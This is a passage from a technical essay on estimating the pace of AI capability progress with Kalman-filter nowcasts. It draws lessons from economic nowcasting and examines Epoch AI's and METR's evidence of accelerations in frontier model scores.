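Buncic (2021) shows that the method was applied incorrectly in a well-known model of the natural interest rate, which made the estimated drift far too large and exaggerated the downward trend in the natural rate. TomDoan, in *Stock and Watson JASA 1998 (Median Unbiased Estimator)*, warns that the article's table of medians contains considerable simulation error, and offers a larger table. Neither table suits the ECI, because both assume that noise in one period's growth does not cancel out in the next, whereas an error in an index score that raises measured growth in one period lowers it in the next. Analysts of AI progress would have to simulate their own table, using the real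 release dates and noise.

*An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) replaces maximum likelihood with generalised least squares, a form of regression that allows errors to have unequal variances and be correlated, and reports a negligible risk of pile-up at zero. A nonzero estimate can still be wrong, however, and no method can extract much information about drift from a few scores.

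### Setting q with a prior

An explicit prior is more practical for a short AI series. Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% to q = 0, q = 25 and q = 100. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood in the running example and rescaling gives 30%, 51% and 18%, so the scores barely change the prior. The average rate across the three settings is 15.7 points a year with a standard deviation of 3.6, close to the earlier result for q = 25 alone.

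Past changes give a rough idea of which values of q are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that growth rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in 2024, which is one shift of 7 points in the three and a half years after GPT-4. Squaring the shift and dividing by the period gives q = 14. Adding METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic rose from about 15 to about 29 points a year raises q to 70. But two shifts are too few for a reliable estimate, and a nowcast should be used to test claims like METR's rather than be built on them. A range from 4 to 100 covers both values, and an analyst can publish the nowcast at each end.

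### Hindsight and the end of the series

The latest estimate is the least reliable because no later scores exist to correct it. Once many later scores have arrived, the smoother's error variance for a past rate is a quarter of the filter's. With q at 25, the standard deviation of the error falls from 3.4 to 1.7 points a year. An analyst can therefore expect today's estimate to change by about 2.9 points a year as later scores arrive, even if nobody revises a score.

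Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, measured how much estimates of the output gap, which is how far an economy's output lies above or below its trend, were later revised. They applied eight methods to the US data available in each quarter from 1966 to 1997, and again to the data available in 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Depending on the method, the real-time and final estimates had opposite signs 22% to 49% of the time.

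One of the eight methods, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, is the same trend model with the noise variance fixed at 1,600 times the quarterly rate-shock variance. Its real-time estimate of trend growth lags by √2 × 1600^(1/4) = 8.9 quarters, more than two years, according to the delay formula. Its real-time gap estimates had the wrong sign 41% of the time.

Comparing two other models shows the effect of letting the trend rate drift. The Harvey–Clark model lets the rate change, while the Watson model holds it constant, and both add a business cycle. The figures are percentages of output, and the first four rows are typical sizes (root mean squares).

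| | Drifting trend rate | Constant trend rate |
|---|---|---|
| Revision from corrected data | 0.66 | 1.19 |
| Revision from re-estimated parameters | 0.37 | 1.68 |
| Revision from hindsight | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| Total revision | 1.82 | 2.78 |
| Standard error implied by the model | 1.75 | 1.88 |

In the drifting model, most of the revision came from hindsight, so better data would not have solved the problem. The constant-rate model did worse because US growth slowed over the period. Every few years of new data lowered its estimate of the constant rate, which changed its estimates of the gap for the whole period. Its revisions were also significantly larger than its standard errors implied, while the drifting model's were about as large as expected. An AI nowcast with q set to zero would have both faults.

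The errors were especially large near business cycle peaks. In the three quarters around each peak, all eight methods underestimated the gap on average, seven of them by more than 1.5% of output. Adding inflation data did not make the estimates more reliable, because the extra parameters introduced their own errors.

A wrong central estimate can still be useful if its interval accurately reflects the uncertainty. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* argues for judging the estimates together with their uncertainty. By that standard the drifting model did reasonably well. Its 95% interval included zero in almost every quarter, which showed that even the sign of the gap was in doubt.

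The output gap is a level relative to a trend, so these percentages don't apply to the rate of AI progress. But an AI nowcast has the same weakness at the end of the series, because it also has to separate a change in trend from temporary deviations without later data.

### How slowly economists noticed changes in productivity growth

Productivity growth is a closer parallel because economists were also trying to estimate a rate. US output per hour grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, 1.5% in the 1970s and nearly 3% again from the late 1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) compared what forecasters believed at the time with the output of a simple Kalman filter.

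Forecasters were slow to recognize both the growth slowdown of the 1970s and the pickup of the 1990s. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, put trend growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Economists took about five years to appreciate the full size of the slowdown. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but most forecasts hardly moved until 1999 and then jumped in 2000.

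| Estimated trend growth, % a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Filter, data available at the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Filter, data as revised by 2004 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Poor data explain part of the delay. The first published figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7%, which had been revised to 2.5% by early 1999. But the last row shows that the filter would have been slow even with the revised data.

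The filter's rule is

new trend estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest growth − old estimate)

gain = (φ / 2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

where φ is the variance of yearly changes in the trend rate divided by the variance of one-off changes in the level of productivity. Edge and colleagues used a gain of 0.115 a year, which corresponds to φ = 0.015. After five years, this filter has absorbed 46% of a change in the trend, and its mean delay is (1 − 0.115) / 0.115 = 7.7 years. A higher gain of 0.22 would cut the delay to three and a half years, but its estimates swung more than the forecasters' did.

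The forecasters were not necessarily wrong to react slowly. Year-to-year changes in productivity growth were about as large as the shifts in its trend, so reacting faster would have raised more false alarms. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), from Australia's central bank, notes that economists' views of long-run growth have differed widely within a short time. It concludes that the true rate changes often, is hard to identify in real time, or both.

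AI progress is easier to track in one respect, because a change in its rate can soon become large relative to the noise in the scores. If the rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, the level after a year is 15 points higher than it would have been, or ten times the noise in a single score. This is why the delays in the AI example are months rather than years.

### Jumps that are not a change of pace

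The productivity model assumes that observers measure the level of productivity perfectly. Its long delay comes entirely from one-off changes in the level, which look at first like faster growth. AI capability may also jump without any lasting change in the rate, as in the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. If such jumps add a variance of j to the level each year, the delay becomes

delay = √(2 × √(w/q) + j/q) years

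If q is 25 and jumps typically move the level by 2 points a year, j is 4 and the delay rises from 5.5 to 7.3 months. With perfect tests (w = 0), the delay would still be √(4/25) = 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. Better benchmarks can therefore remove only part of the lag, because it takes time to tell a jump in the level from a change in pace.

More recent work in economics is more optimistic. In *Tracking the slowdown in long-run GDP growth*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2017) built a dynamic factor model in which both long-run growth and the size of business-cycle swings can change. They report that, on real-time data, the model detects shifts in long-run growth promptly and reliably. They also find that most of the recent US slowdown came before the recession of 2008 and 2009, but they published that finding with about a decade of hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the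 model detects a change.

In *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2021) estimate a later model from 29 monthly and quarterly series, which offers more direct evidence. In the 2010s, professional forecasters and the Federal Reserve's policymakers repeatedly overestimated growth over longer horizons. Letting long-run growth drift removed this bias from the model's forecasts. Letting the rate of AI progress drift would similarly keep an old pace from biasing every forecast, even if the date of the change remained unclear.

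### Delays before a score reaches the filter

All these delays start when a score becomes available. If the outside delays described earlier, from training to release and from release to a published score, stay constant, they simply add to the filter's own:

total delay = filter delay + outside delay

variance of the rate = q × total delay

Suppose a model comes out three months after its training ends and its score appears a month later. With q at 25, the estimate of how fast laboratories are advancing then lags by an average of 5.5 + 4 = 9.5 months, and the standard deviation rises from 3.4 to 4.5 points per year. For the pace of publicly available AI, only the month between release and score is added, so the average lag is 5.5 + 1 = 6.5 months.

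Unlike the filter's lag, delays outside the filter can be shortened by a decision, such as publishing sooner. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues report that France, Germany and Italy cut the wait for their first GDP figures from six weeks to four in October 2015. Publishing AI test results two weeks sooner would shorten the total delay about as much as collecting 40% more scores each year.

Laboratories can avoid most of the delay that outsiders face by testing their own unreleased models. With q at 25, a laboratory that tested every month with an error of 0.5 points would have a mean delay of 2.9 months. Outsiders who rely on public scores would learn of a change in that laboratory's pace more than half a year after its own staff.

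## Testing the nowcast before relying on it

An analyst should test a nowcast of AI progress before anyone acts on it, because the model may miss real changes or show false ones. The tests, in order, are to run the model on simulated data, rerun it on past data, compare its forecasts with those of simpler models, and check how often its intervals contain the actual scores. These tests require a method with fixed rules because, as Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues point out, nobody can evaluate an informal judgement about the economy after the event.

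### Simulating a known change

The analyst invents a path for true capability, such as 15 points a year until a chosen date and 30 afterwards. They then add noise, keep scores only for realistic release dates, and run the whole nowcasting procedure on the result. Repeating this 1,000 times with fresh noise shows how often and how soon the method detects the change. Another 1,000 runs with steady progress give the false alarm rate. If that rate is about 10%, this many runs estimate it to within about 2 percentage points.

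A third set of runs should contain a one-off jump in the level and no change in the rate. The table gives the average estimated rate, in points a year, for the filter from the previous section with q at 25, eight scores a year and noise of 1.5 points. The true rate starts at 15.

| Months after the change | Rate doubles to 30 | Level jumps by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18.0 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
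| 9 | 27.2 | 19.3 |
| 12 | 29.6 | 17.0 |

At three months, the jump looks more like an acceleration than the real acceleration does. Just over two months after the jump, even the lower end of the average 90% interval is above 15. The two cases become clearly distinguishable only after about nine months, so an analyst who simulates only changes in the rate will be too confident in early alarms.

### The simulation by Ho and colleagues

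Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method detects an acceleration. In their example settings, 600 models come out at random times between 2020 and 2030. Capability rises linearly until the start of 2027, when the slope increases by a chosen factor. They say they based the initial slope on the 0.55 units a year in the real data, although their example of 3.5 units over ten years gives 0.35 a year.

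Each model's capability also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about 1.2 ECI points. The printed formula adds this noise only before the break. If the code did the same, the simulation made detection easier than it should have been.

The simulation also includes 30 benchmarks, whose difficulty rises at the original pace throughout. Each model is tested on a random quarter of them, and only scores between 5% and 95% count. Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities from these scores, as they do with real data, and then fit two connected straight lines, mainly to the frontier models. They estimate both slopes and the date of the bend as part of the fit, and record an acceleration if the second slope divided by the first exceeds a threshold.

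With baseline noise and every model accelerating, the procedure detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Three settings affected the speed of detection:

- Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.
- Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.
- Accelerations of four or eight times were only slightly quicker to detect than a doubling, which surprised Ho and colleagues. A possible reason is that the procedure needs several new frontier models to fit a second line, however steep it is.

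In simulations without any acceleration, the false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

An alarm from this procedure is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an analyst gives a doubling a 10% chance beforehand, and the procedure catches 90% of real doublings. After an alarm, the chance is

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 21%

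It would be 42% with the lowest false alarm rate and 16% with the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag periods for further investigation. On real data, the method produced a ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2, so it would not have raised an alarm.

### Why this looks faster than a filter

The filter in the previous section needed about five and a half months to reflect half of a doubling. Part of the difference from the simulation comes from the data. The simulation has 60 models a year, all scattered around one line, while the real ECI frontier gains about eight records a year. With 60 scores a year and noise of 1.2 points, the filter's mean delay would fall to 3.0 months. The simulated scores also have no publication delays, one-off jumps or revisions.

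The rest comes from accepting false alarms. An analyst can make the same filter raise an alarm just as quickly by lowering the estimated rate that triggers one.

| Alarm threshold (points a year) | Months until the average estimate reaches it after a doubling | Chance of exceeding it on a given date at a steady 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 17 | 2.3 | 12% |
| 18 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 20.6 | 4.5 | 0.05% |

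At the last threshold, the 90% interval no longer includes 15. The chance of at least one false alarm over a year is higher than the figure in the last column, because the estimate can cross the threshold at many points during the year. An alarm also doesn't show how large the change is. When the filter's estimate first crosses 17, it reflects only 13% of the change, which could still be either a doubling or a modest speed-up.

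### Replaying history

A replay runs the model at each past date using only the data that existed then, which requires archived copies of the data. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) did this in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* for every quarter from the spring of 2006. They re-estimated the parameters each quarter and updated the nowcast every Friday, using the figures as first published. They call the results historical reconstructions because the statistical techniques are newer than most of the data. An analyst who designs a model after seeing how history turned out has an advantage over forecasters at the time.

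In a simpler replay for AI, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to frontier capabilities up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. They deliberately chose a date just before reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared. The models that followed were slightly more capable than the line predicted, and every one that set a record was a reasoning model.

The forecast fell further short when its data went back to 2019 instead of 2023, because progress had been slower in the early years. A filter with a positive q would have given those years less weight, but it could not have predicted reasoning models either.

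A single replay from a chosen date demonstrates the method but doesn't test it. A fuller version would start a new forecast every month, include quiet periods, and refit the index each time using only benchmarks that existed by then.

### Scoring forecasts against simple rivals

Nobody publishes true capability, so an analyst has to test forecasts of quantities that do become public, most directly the next model's score. The table shows how many ECI points each record in the running example lay above or below its forecast. The last column is the root mean square error, a typical error size that gives large misses extra weight.

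| Method | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.3 Codex | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.0 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +1.8 | 1.1 |
| Constant 15 points a year from GPT-5 | −0.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.6 | 1.0 |
| Slope of the two latest scores | +0.5 | −2.0 | +1.5 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Line through the last four records | – | – | +0.9 | +1.9 | – |

The filter does not beat the constant rate. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between two methods' squared errors at each date and checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain. Here the average difference is 0.17 in favour of the constant rate, with a standard error of about 0.9, so we can't tell from these four forecasts which method is more accurate. A two-segment line should also be compared, but it has four parameters and needs a longer record.

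Forecasts of the next record are also a poor test of the rate. The next table shows how far a rate 5 points a year too low would shift forecasts made in April 2026, alongside each forecast's standard deviation.

| Forecast | Effect of the wrong rate (points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Next record, 52 days ahead | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Six months ahead | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| One year ahead | 5.0 | 5.3 |

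Longer forecasts reveal a wrong rate much better than short ones, but a year contains only two six-month periods that don't overlap. The analyst should report both short and long forecasts and say how many of the long ones overlap.

GDP nowcasting shows why a nowcast should be tested against simple forecasts. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues replayed US data from 2000 to 2019, re-estimating their model each day new figures came out. Just before the first official GDP figure, a basic dynamic factor model had a typical error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a rule that predicts growth from the previous quarter's growth alone. That difference could easily be chance. At the start of the quarter, the basic model did worse than the rule, with an error of 2.6 against 2.3. Letting long-run growth and volatility change over time reduced the model's error just before the official figure to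 1.8, and letting series respond to the common factor at different speeds reduced it to 1.5.

Average errors can also hide failures in the periods that matter most. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues note that the simple rule did well in quiet times but failed to track recessions. For AI, the analyst should report errors separately for the months after a suspected change of pace.

An analyst could also leave a whole series out of the model and predict it. For example, they could fit the nowcast without METR's time horizons and check whether the estimated rate predicts how fast those horizons grow. Donahue's forecast of Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was a test of this kind, but not a demanding one, because METR's result was too imprecise.

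Ho and colleagues similarly refitted the index 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared recent benchmarks that leading companies report with recent ones that the companies don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but random splits often produced gaps almost as large. This comparison only concerns the level of the scores, so to check the growth rate, an analyst would have to find out whether the gap grows over time.

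### Checking the intervals

If 90% intervals are accurate, about nine in ten later scores should fall inside them. This check must use the interval for the next score, which is wider than the interval for the hidden level because it includes measurement noise.

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues checked 68% intervals for 80 quarters of GDP growth. If the intervals were accurate, about 26 results should have fallen outside them, with a standard deviation of about √(80 × 0.32 × 0.68) = 4.2. With their full model, 27 fell outside. With the basic model, only 17 did, about two standard deviations too few, because it assumed constant volatility, which made its intervals too wide during long, calm expansions.

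In the running example, all five records lay within one standard deviation of the filter's predictions. This suggests that the noise setting may be too high, but five results are far too few to establish that, since accurate intervals would produce the same outcome 15% of the time. At eight records a year, collecting 80 results would take a decade, and for most of that time the evidence will have to come mainly from simulations.

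Very wide intervals would contain almost every outcome, so coverage alone is not enough to test a nowcast. Labonne (2024), in *Asymmetric uncertainty*, therefore judges GDP nowcasts by calibration (how reliable the stated uncertainty is) and sharpness (how close the predicted probabilities come to the actual figures).

The log score is a single measure that rewards both. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result. For a normal forecast, it is the same term, apart from a constant, that is summed in the maximum likelihood estimation of q. Wide intervals lower the score, and so do results that fall outside narrow ones. In the GDP replay, the average score was −1.80 for the full model and −2.13 for the basic one. The difference of 0.33 means that the full model typically gave the actual figures a density e^0.33 ≈ 1.4 times as high as the basic model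 did.

### GDP nowcasts in the pandemic

The spring of 2020 tested GDP nowcasts on a change far outside the range of the data they were fitted to. The table compares estimates of US growth as annualised percentages. The Atlanta figure for the third quarter and the original New York model's figure are from 25 September, before the quarter ended.

| | Second quarter of 2020 | Third quarter of 2020 |
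|---|---|---|
| New York Fed, original model | −13.7 | 14.1 |
| Atlanta Fed | −32.1 | 32.0 |
| New York Fed, rebuilt model (reconstruction) | −36.6 | 24.9 |
| First official figure | −32.9 | 33.1 |
| Third official figure | −31.4 | 33.4 |

The original New York model, a dynamic factor model, missed more than half of the collapse, according to figures in FXStreet's *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q3 2020 rises to 16.8%* (2020). *Q3 GDP Forecasts* (Calculated Risk, 2020) shows that it also missed more than half of the rebound. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2020) published the third official figure for the second quarter at the end of September.

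Atlanta's model, which adds up forecasts of GDP's components, ended very close, at −32.1% (investingLive, *Final Atlanta Fed GDPNow forecast -32.1%*, 2020). But its estimate had fallen from −12.1% on 30 April to −53.8% on 4 June (table from the Atlanta Fed, 2020), so anyone who relied on it in early June would have been about 20 points too pessimistic. An AI nowcast is always in the position of that June estimate, because nearly complete data never arrive to correct it.

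Antolin-Diaz and colleagues explain that factor models struggled because they rely on the usual relations between series, which broke down during the lockdowns. Services, which normally vary little over the business cycle, shrank sharply. Unemployment claims rose by 332 times their earlier standard deviation, but government support for incomes weakened the usual link between claims and spending. A new training method could similarly change how AI benchmarks relate to one another, and loadings estimated from older AI models would then be misleading.

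The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021, citing uncertainty about the pandemic and the resulting volatility in the data (statement reprinted in investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model*, 2021). Two years later, the bank announced on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, that weekly nowcasts were returning with a rebuilt model.

### What later designs changed

The rebuilt model lets the size of shocks vary. For each factor and each series,

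ln σ²(t) = ln σ²(t − 1) + random change

so a run of large surprises raises the estimated volatility and makes the intervals wider. The model can also multiply an individual shock's usual size by a factor of 2 to 5, which lets it treat an extreme month as an outlier. Almuzara and colleagues added a special factor as well, active only from March to September 2020, for series that the pandemic moved together.

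These changes did not solve the problem. In the reconstruction, the nowcast for the second quarter fell to −143.1% in early May before it recovered. The final 68% interval was only 2.8 points wide, but the first official figure was 3.7 points from its centre. For the third quarter, the interval was 2.7 points wide and the first official figure was 8.2 points from its centre. The model made these errors even though its designers knew about the pandemic when they built it.

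Its mean squared error also rose from 1.3 before the pandemic to 7.7 between late 2020 and early 2023. Predicting 2% growth in each of those ten quarters would have given an error of 9.0, only slightly worse.

Antolin-Diaz and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because they finalized their model before the end of 2019 and did not change it afterwards. On 1 June 2020 it forecast a sudden drop and a quick but partial rebound, which is roughly what happened. Their model uses Student-t errors instead of normally distributed ones. These have heavier tails, so the model assigns extreme values a higher probability. When American retail sales fell by 20% in April 2020, it treated much of the fall as a one-off and correctly forecast a strong recovery in May.

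Heavy-tailed errors work by giving an extreme reading a larger noise variance. If e is the surprise and R the usual variance, the new variance is

R × (ν + e²/R) / (ν + 1)

where a smaller ν means heavier tails. The table applies this formula, with ν = 4, to the running example just before GPT-5.5 Pro's score. It shows roughly how much a surprise would raise the estimated rate, in points a year.

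| Score above prediction (points) | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 1.7 |

With heavy tails, a 10-point surprise moves the estimated rate less than a 5-point one. This protects the nowcast from a faulty score, but the filter would also discount the first sign of a real breakthrough. This is a bigger problem than with retail sales, because a capability gain usually persists. An analyst who uses heavy tails should simulate large, lasting jumps and measure how much the heavy tails delay the filter's response.

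Testing on quiet periods can't replace such simulations. Allowing for heavy tails hardly changed the GDP model's typical error from 2000 to 2019, and the benefit became clear only in 2020. Time-varying volatility is even harder to apply to AI, because the New York model estimates it from 35 series, some starting as early as 1985.

Better average accuracy also doesn't show which model is right when two disagree in a particular case. O'Keeffe and Petrova built another model at the New York Fed that reduced typical errors by 15% and improved the log score by 20% compared with the bank's current one. When the new model gave its nowcast of −3.16% for early 2025, the current one gave +2.58%. The two usually agree, but a user who saw only one would not have known how heavily the result depended on the model.

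### A checklist for someone else's nowcast

- Did the analyst publish past estimates at the time, or only reconstruct them later?
- Did they fix the series, scale and noise settings before the latest scores arrived?
- How often does the method report an acceleration in simulations that contain none, including simulations with a single jump?
- At that false alarm rate, how many months does it take to detect a doubled rate?
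- Have its forecasts six months ahead beaten a constant rate, and over how many separate periods?
- How many later scores has the analyst checked against the intervals, and what share fell inside?
- How much does the estimate change without its most influential score, or under a different model?

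## Interpreting a rise in the estimated rate

A rise in the estimated rate of AI progress can come from a lasting increase in the pace, a one-time jump in capability, a change in which models the series includes, or training aimed at the benchmarks. These causes lead to very different forecasts. If the rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and stays there, capability moves another 15 points above its old path every year, whereas a one-time jump of six points leaves it six points above that path.

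### A six-point jump in the running example

Suppose that in the running example, Gemini 3 Pro and all later records had scored six points higher, with no change in the true rate. The rate gain for Gemini 3 Pro was 0.65, so the estimated rate for November 2025 would be 6 × 0.65 = 3.9 points a year higher. A surprise of this size is realistic, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch AI's straight line in November 2026.

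The error then grows before it fades. The filter adds only 58% of the first surprise to its estimate of the level, so the next two scores are also higher than predicted and raise the estimated rate again. The error peaks at 5.8 points a year in February and is still 4.8 in April. If new records kept arriving every 52 days, the error would fall to 2.4 in early August and 0.8 in mid-November, a year after the jump.

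A jump term reduces this error. At a chosen date, the analyst lets the level move by an unknown amount J, with a mean of zero and, for example, a standard deviation of 5 points. This adds 25 to the variance of the predicted level but nothing to its covariance with the rate. The rate gain for Gemini 3 Pro falls from 3.54 / 5.40 = 0.65 to 3.54 / 30.40 = 0.12, because the model now attributes most of any excess over the predicted score to the jump.

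The table shows how much the estimated rate rises after a six-point jump and after a real doubling of the rate that begins just after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Scores are otherwise assumed to match the predictions. The heavy-tailed version uses the variance formula from the previous section, with ν = 4.

| Rise in the estimated rate (points a year) | Nov 2025 | Dec | Feb 2026 | Mar | Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
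| Six-point jump, ordinary filter | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Six-point jump, heavy-tailed noise | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Six-point jump, jump term | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rate up by 15, ordinary filter | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| Rate up by 15, heavy-tailed noise | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.7 |
| Rate up by 15, jump term | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 |

The jump term nearly eliminates the false acceleration, but it delays the response to a real one. In February, the ordinary filter's estimate reflects about half of the doubling. With the jump term, the estimate passes the halfway point only when the April record arrives, eleven weeks later.

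Assuming heavy-tailed noise adds less delay, but it doesn't solve this problem. After a lasting jump, later scores are consistent with the first one, so the filter gradually gives them more weight, and its error ends up slightly larger than the ordinary filter's.

An analyst should choose the date of a jump term for reasons unrelated to the scores, such as the release of a much larger model. If the analyst adds one whenever a score is surprisingly high, the model will treat the start of any real acceleration as a jump.

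Later prediction errors help distinguish the two cases. After the six-point jump, the ordinary filter's five innovations are 6.0, 2.3, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.9, so it soon predicts too much. After the doubling, they are 4.2, 2.5, 3.1, 2.4 and 2.2, and the filter keeps predicting too little until its estimated rate catches up.

If one of these two explanations is true, the scores up to February would typically favour it by about 3 to 1, those up to March by 8 to 1, and those up to April by 25 to 1. Telling the explanations apart takes longer in real cases, because nobody knows the size or date of the change in advance.

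### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI has the best evidence that the rate of progress has increased at least once. It first fitted a line with one bend to the ECI scores of record-setting models and found that they rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In April 2026 it compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted them to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark.

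A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, added one observation and repeated the process. On the first three series, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. Reasoning models jumped above the others, and their trend was roughly two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual series well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

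The choice of models is unlikely to explain this result. Epoch AI repeated the comparison with only record-setting models, with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and with two daily versions of the record series, and its broad conclusions held each time.

Epoch AI later found that the ECI frontier rose in a straight line by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The first reasoning model in the series, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points above the previous record, but Epoch AI fitted the 14-point trend only to reasoning models, so the trend excludes that jump. Even without o1-mini, growth from o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 averaged 13.4 points a year. The faster pace therefore lasted, but the straight line means it did not increase again before the summer of 2026.

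The comparison with non-reasoning models is less convincing. In the same table, their record rose by only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the following year, to GPT-4.5. Progress in non-reasoning models therefore also sped up, and their record was already rising in the spring and summer of 2024, before o1-mini came out. Either something besides reasoning contributed to the acceleration, or GPT-4's score is too high, which is possible because its 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Epoch AI acknowledges that the split is not clean, since companies also began using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computation per answer at about the same time.

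Training aimed at tests is harder to rule out. The three series that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have deliberately trained models to do better. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The evidence supports a lasting acceleration on checkable tasks, and perhaps a smaller one elsewhere.

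### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 concerns a possible second acceleration, this time at one company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen staff and examined training computation, headcount, AI use and scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models for the work.

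The results include three ranges that are easy to confuse:

- On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier pace since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This covers statistical error under one method.
- Under other reasonable analysis choices, the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny.
- METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement also uses evidence from outside the index and covers only well-specified tasks.

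If the earlier pace was 15 points a year, the last range runs from about 20 to 45 points. Most METR staff on the project share the central judgement, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

The weight given to the estimate of 1.9 should also depend on how much the pace could plausibly have changed. With a rate-shock variance of 25, the rate typically moves by 5 points a year over twelve months, so an increase from 15 to 29 would be a 2.8-standard-deviation event. METR's interval implies an error of about the same size, so an analyst could give the old pace and the new estimate equal weight and arrive at 22 points a year, or 1.5 times the old pace. With a variance of 100, the new estimate would get more weight and the result would be 26 points, or about 1.75 times. On these rough figures, an analyst can take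 METR's data at face value and still reasonably expect less than a doubling.

METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index favours checkable tasks, because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, or because causes other than AI mattered more than METR thinks. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have increased further in recent months and because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

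### Catching up with other laboratories

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The estimated rate may also have risen because Anthropic caught up with its competitors. Todd suggested this in the spring as one explanation for Claude Mythos Preview's high score, and Epoch AI's public scores are consistent with it. Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.1 points below the best model when it came out in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points above the previous record in June 2026. Anthropic therefore gained 3.9 points on the frontier in six and a half months, or about 7 points a year. Its own scores rose by about 23 points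 a year, while the record it had to beat rose by 16. Catching up can't keep speeding up a company's growth once it leads, although the company can still extend its lead.

A separate calculation from the same table, using each new record among Anthropic's own models, gives a rate of 13.2 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.5 from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, with a standard error of about 0.35 on that ratio, so the result is compatible with both no acceleration and METR's 1.9. The table omits Mythos Preview and all of Anthropic's internal models, and METR's estimate relies on both.

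### Why the unreleased models matter

Data from public models alone could reflect an acceleration, a jump at Mythos Preview, or both. thezvi argues that the internal models rule out a jump without an acceleration.

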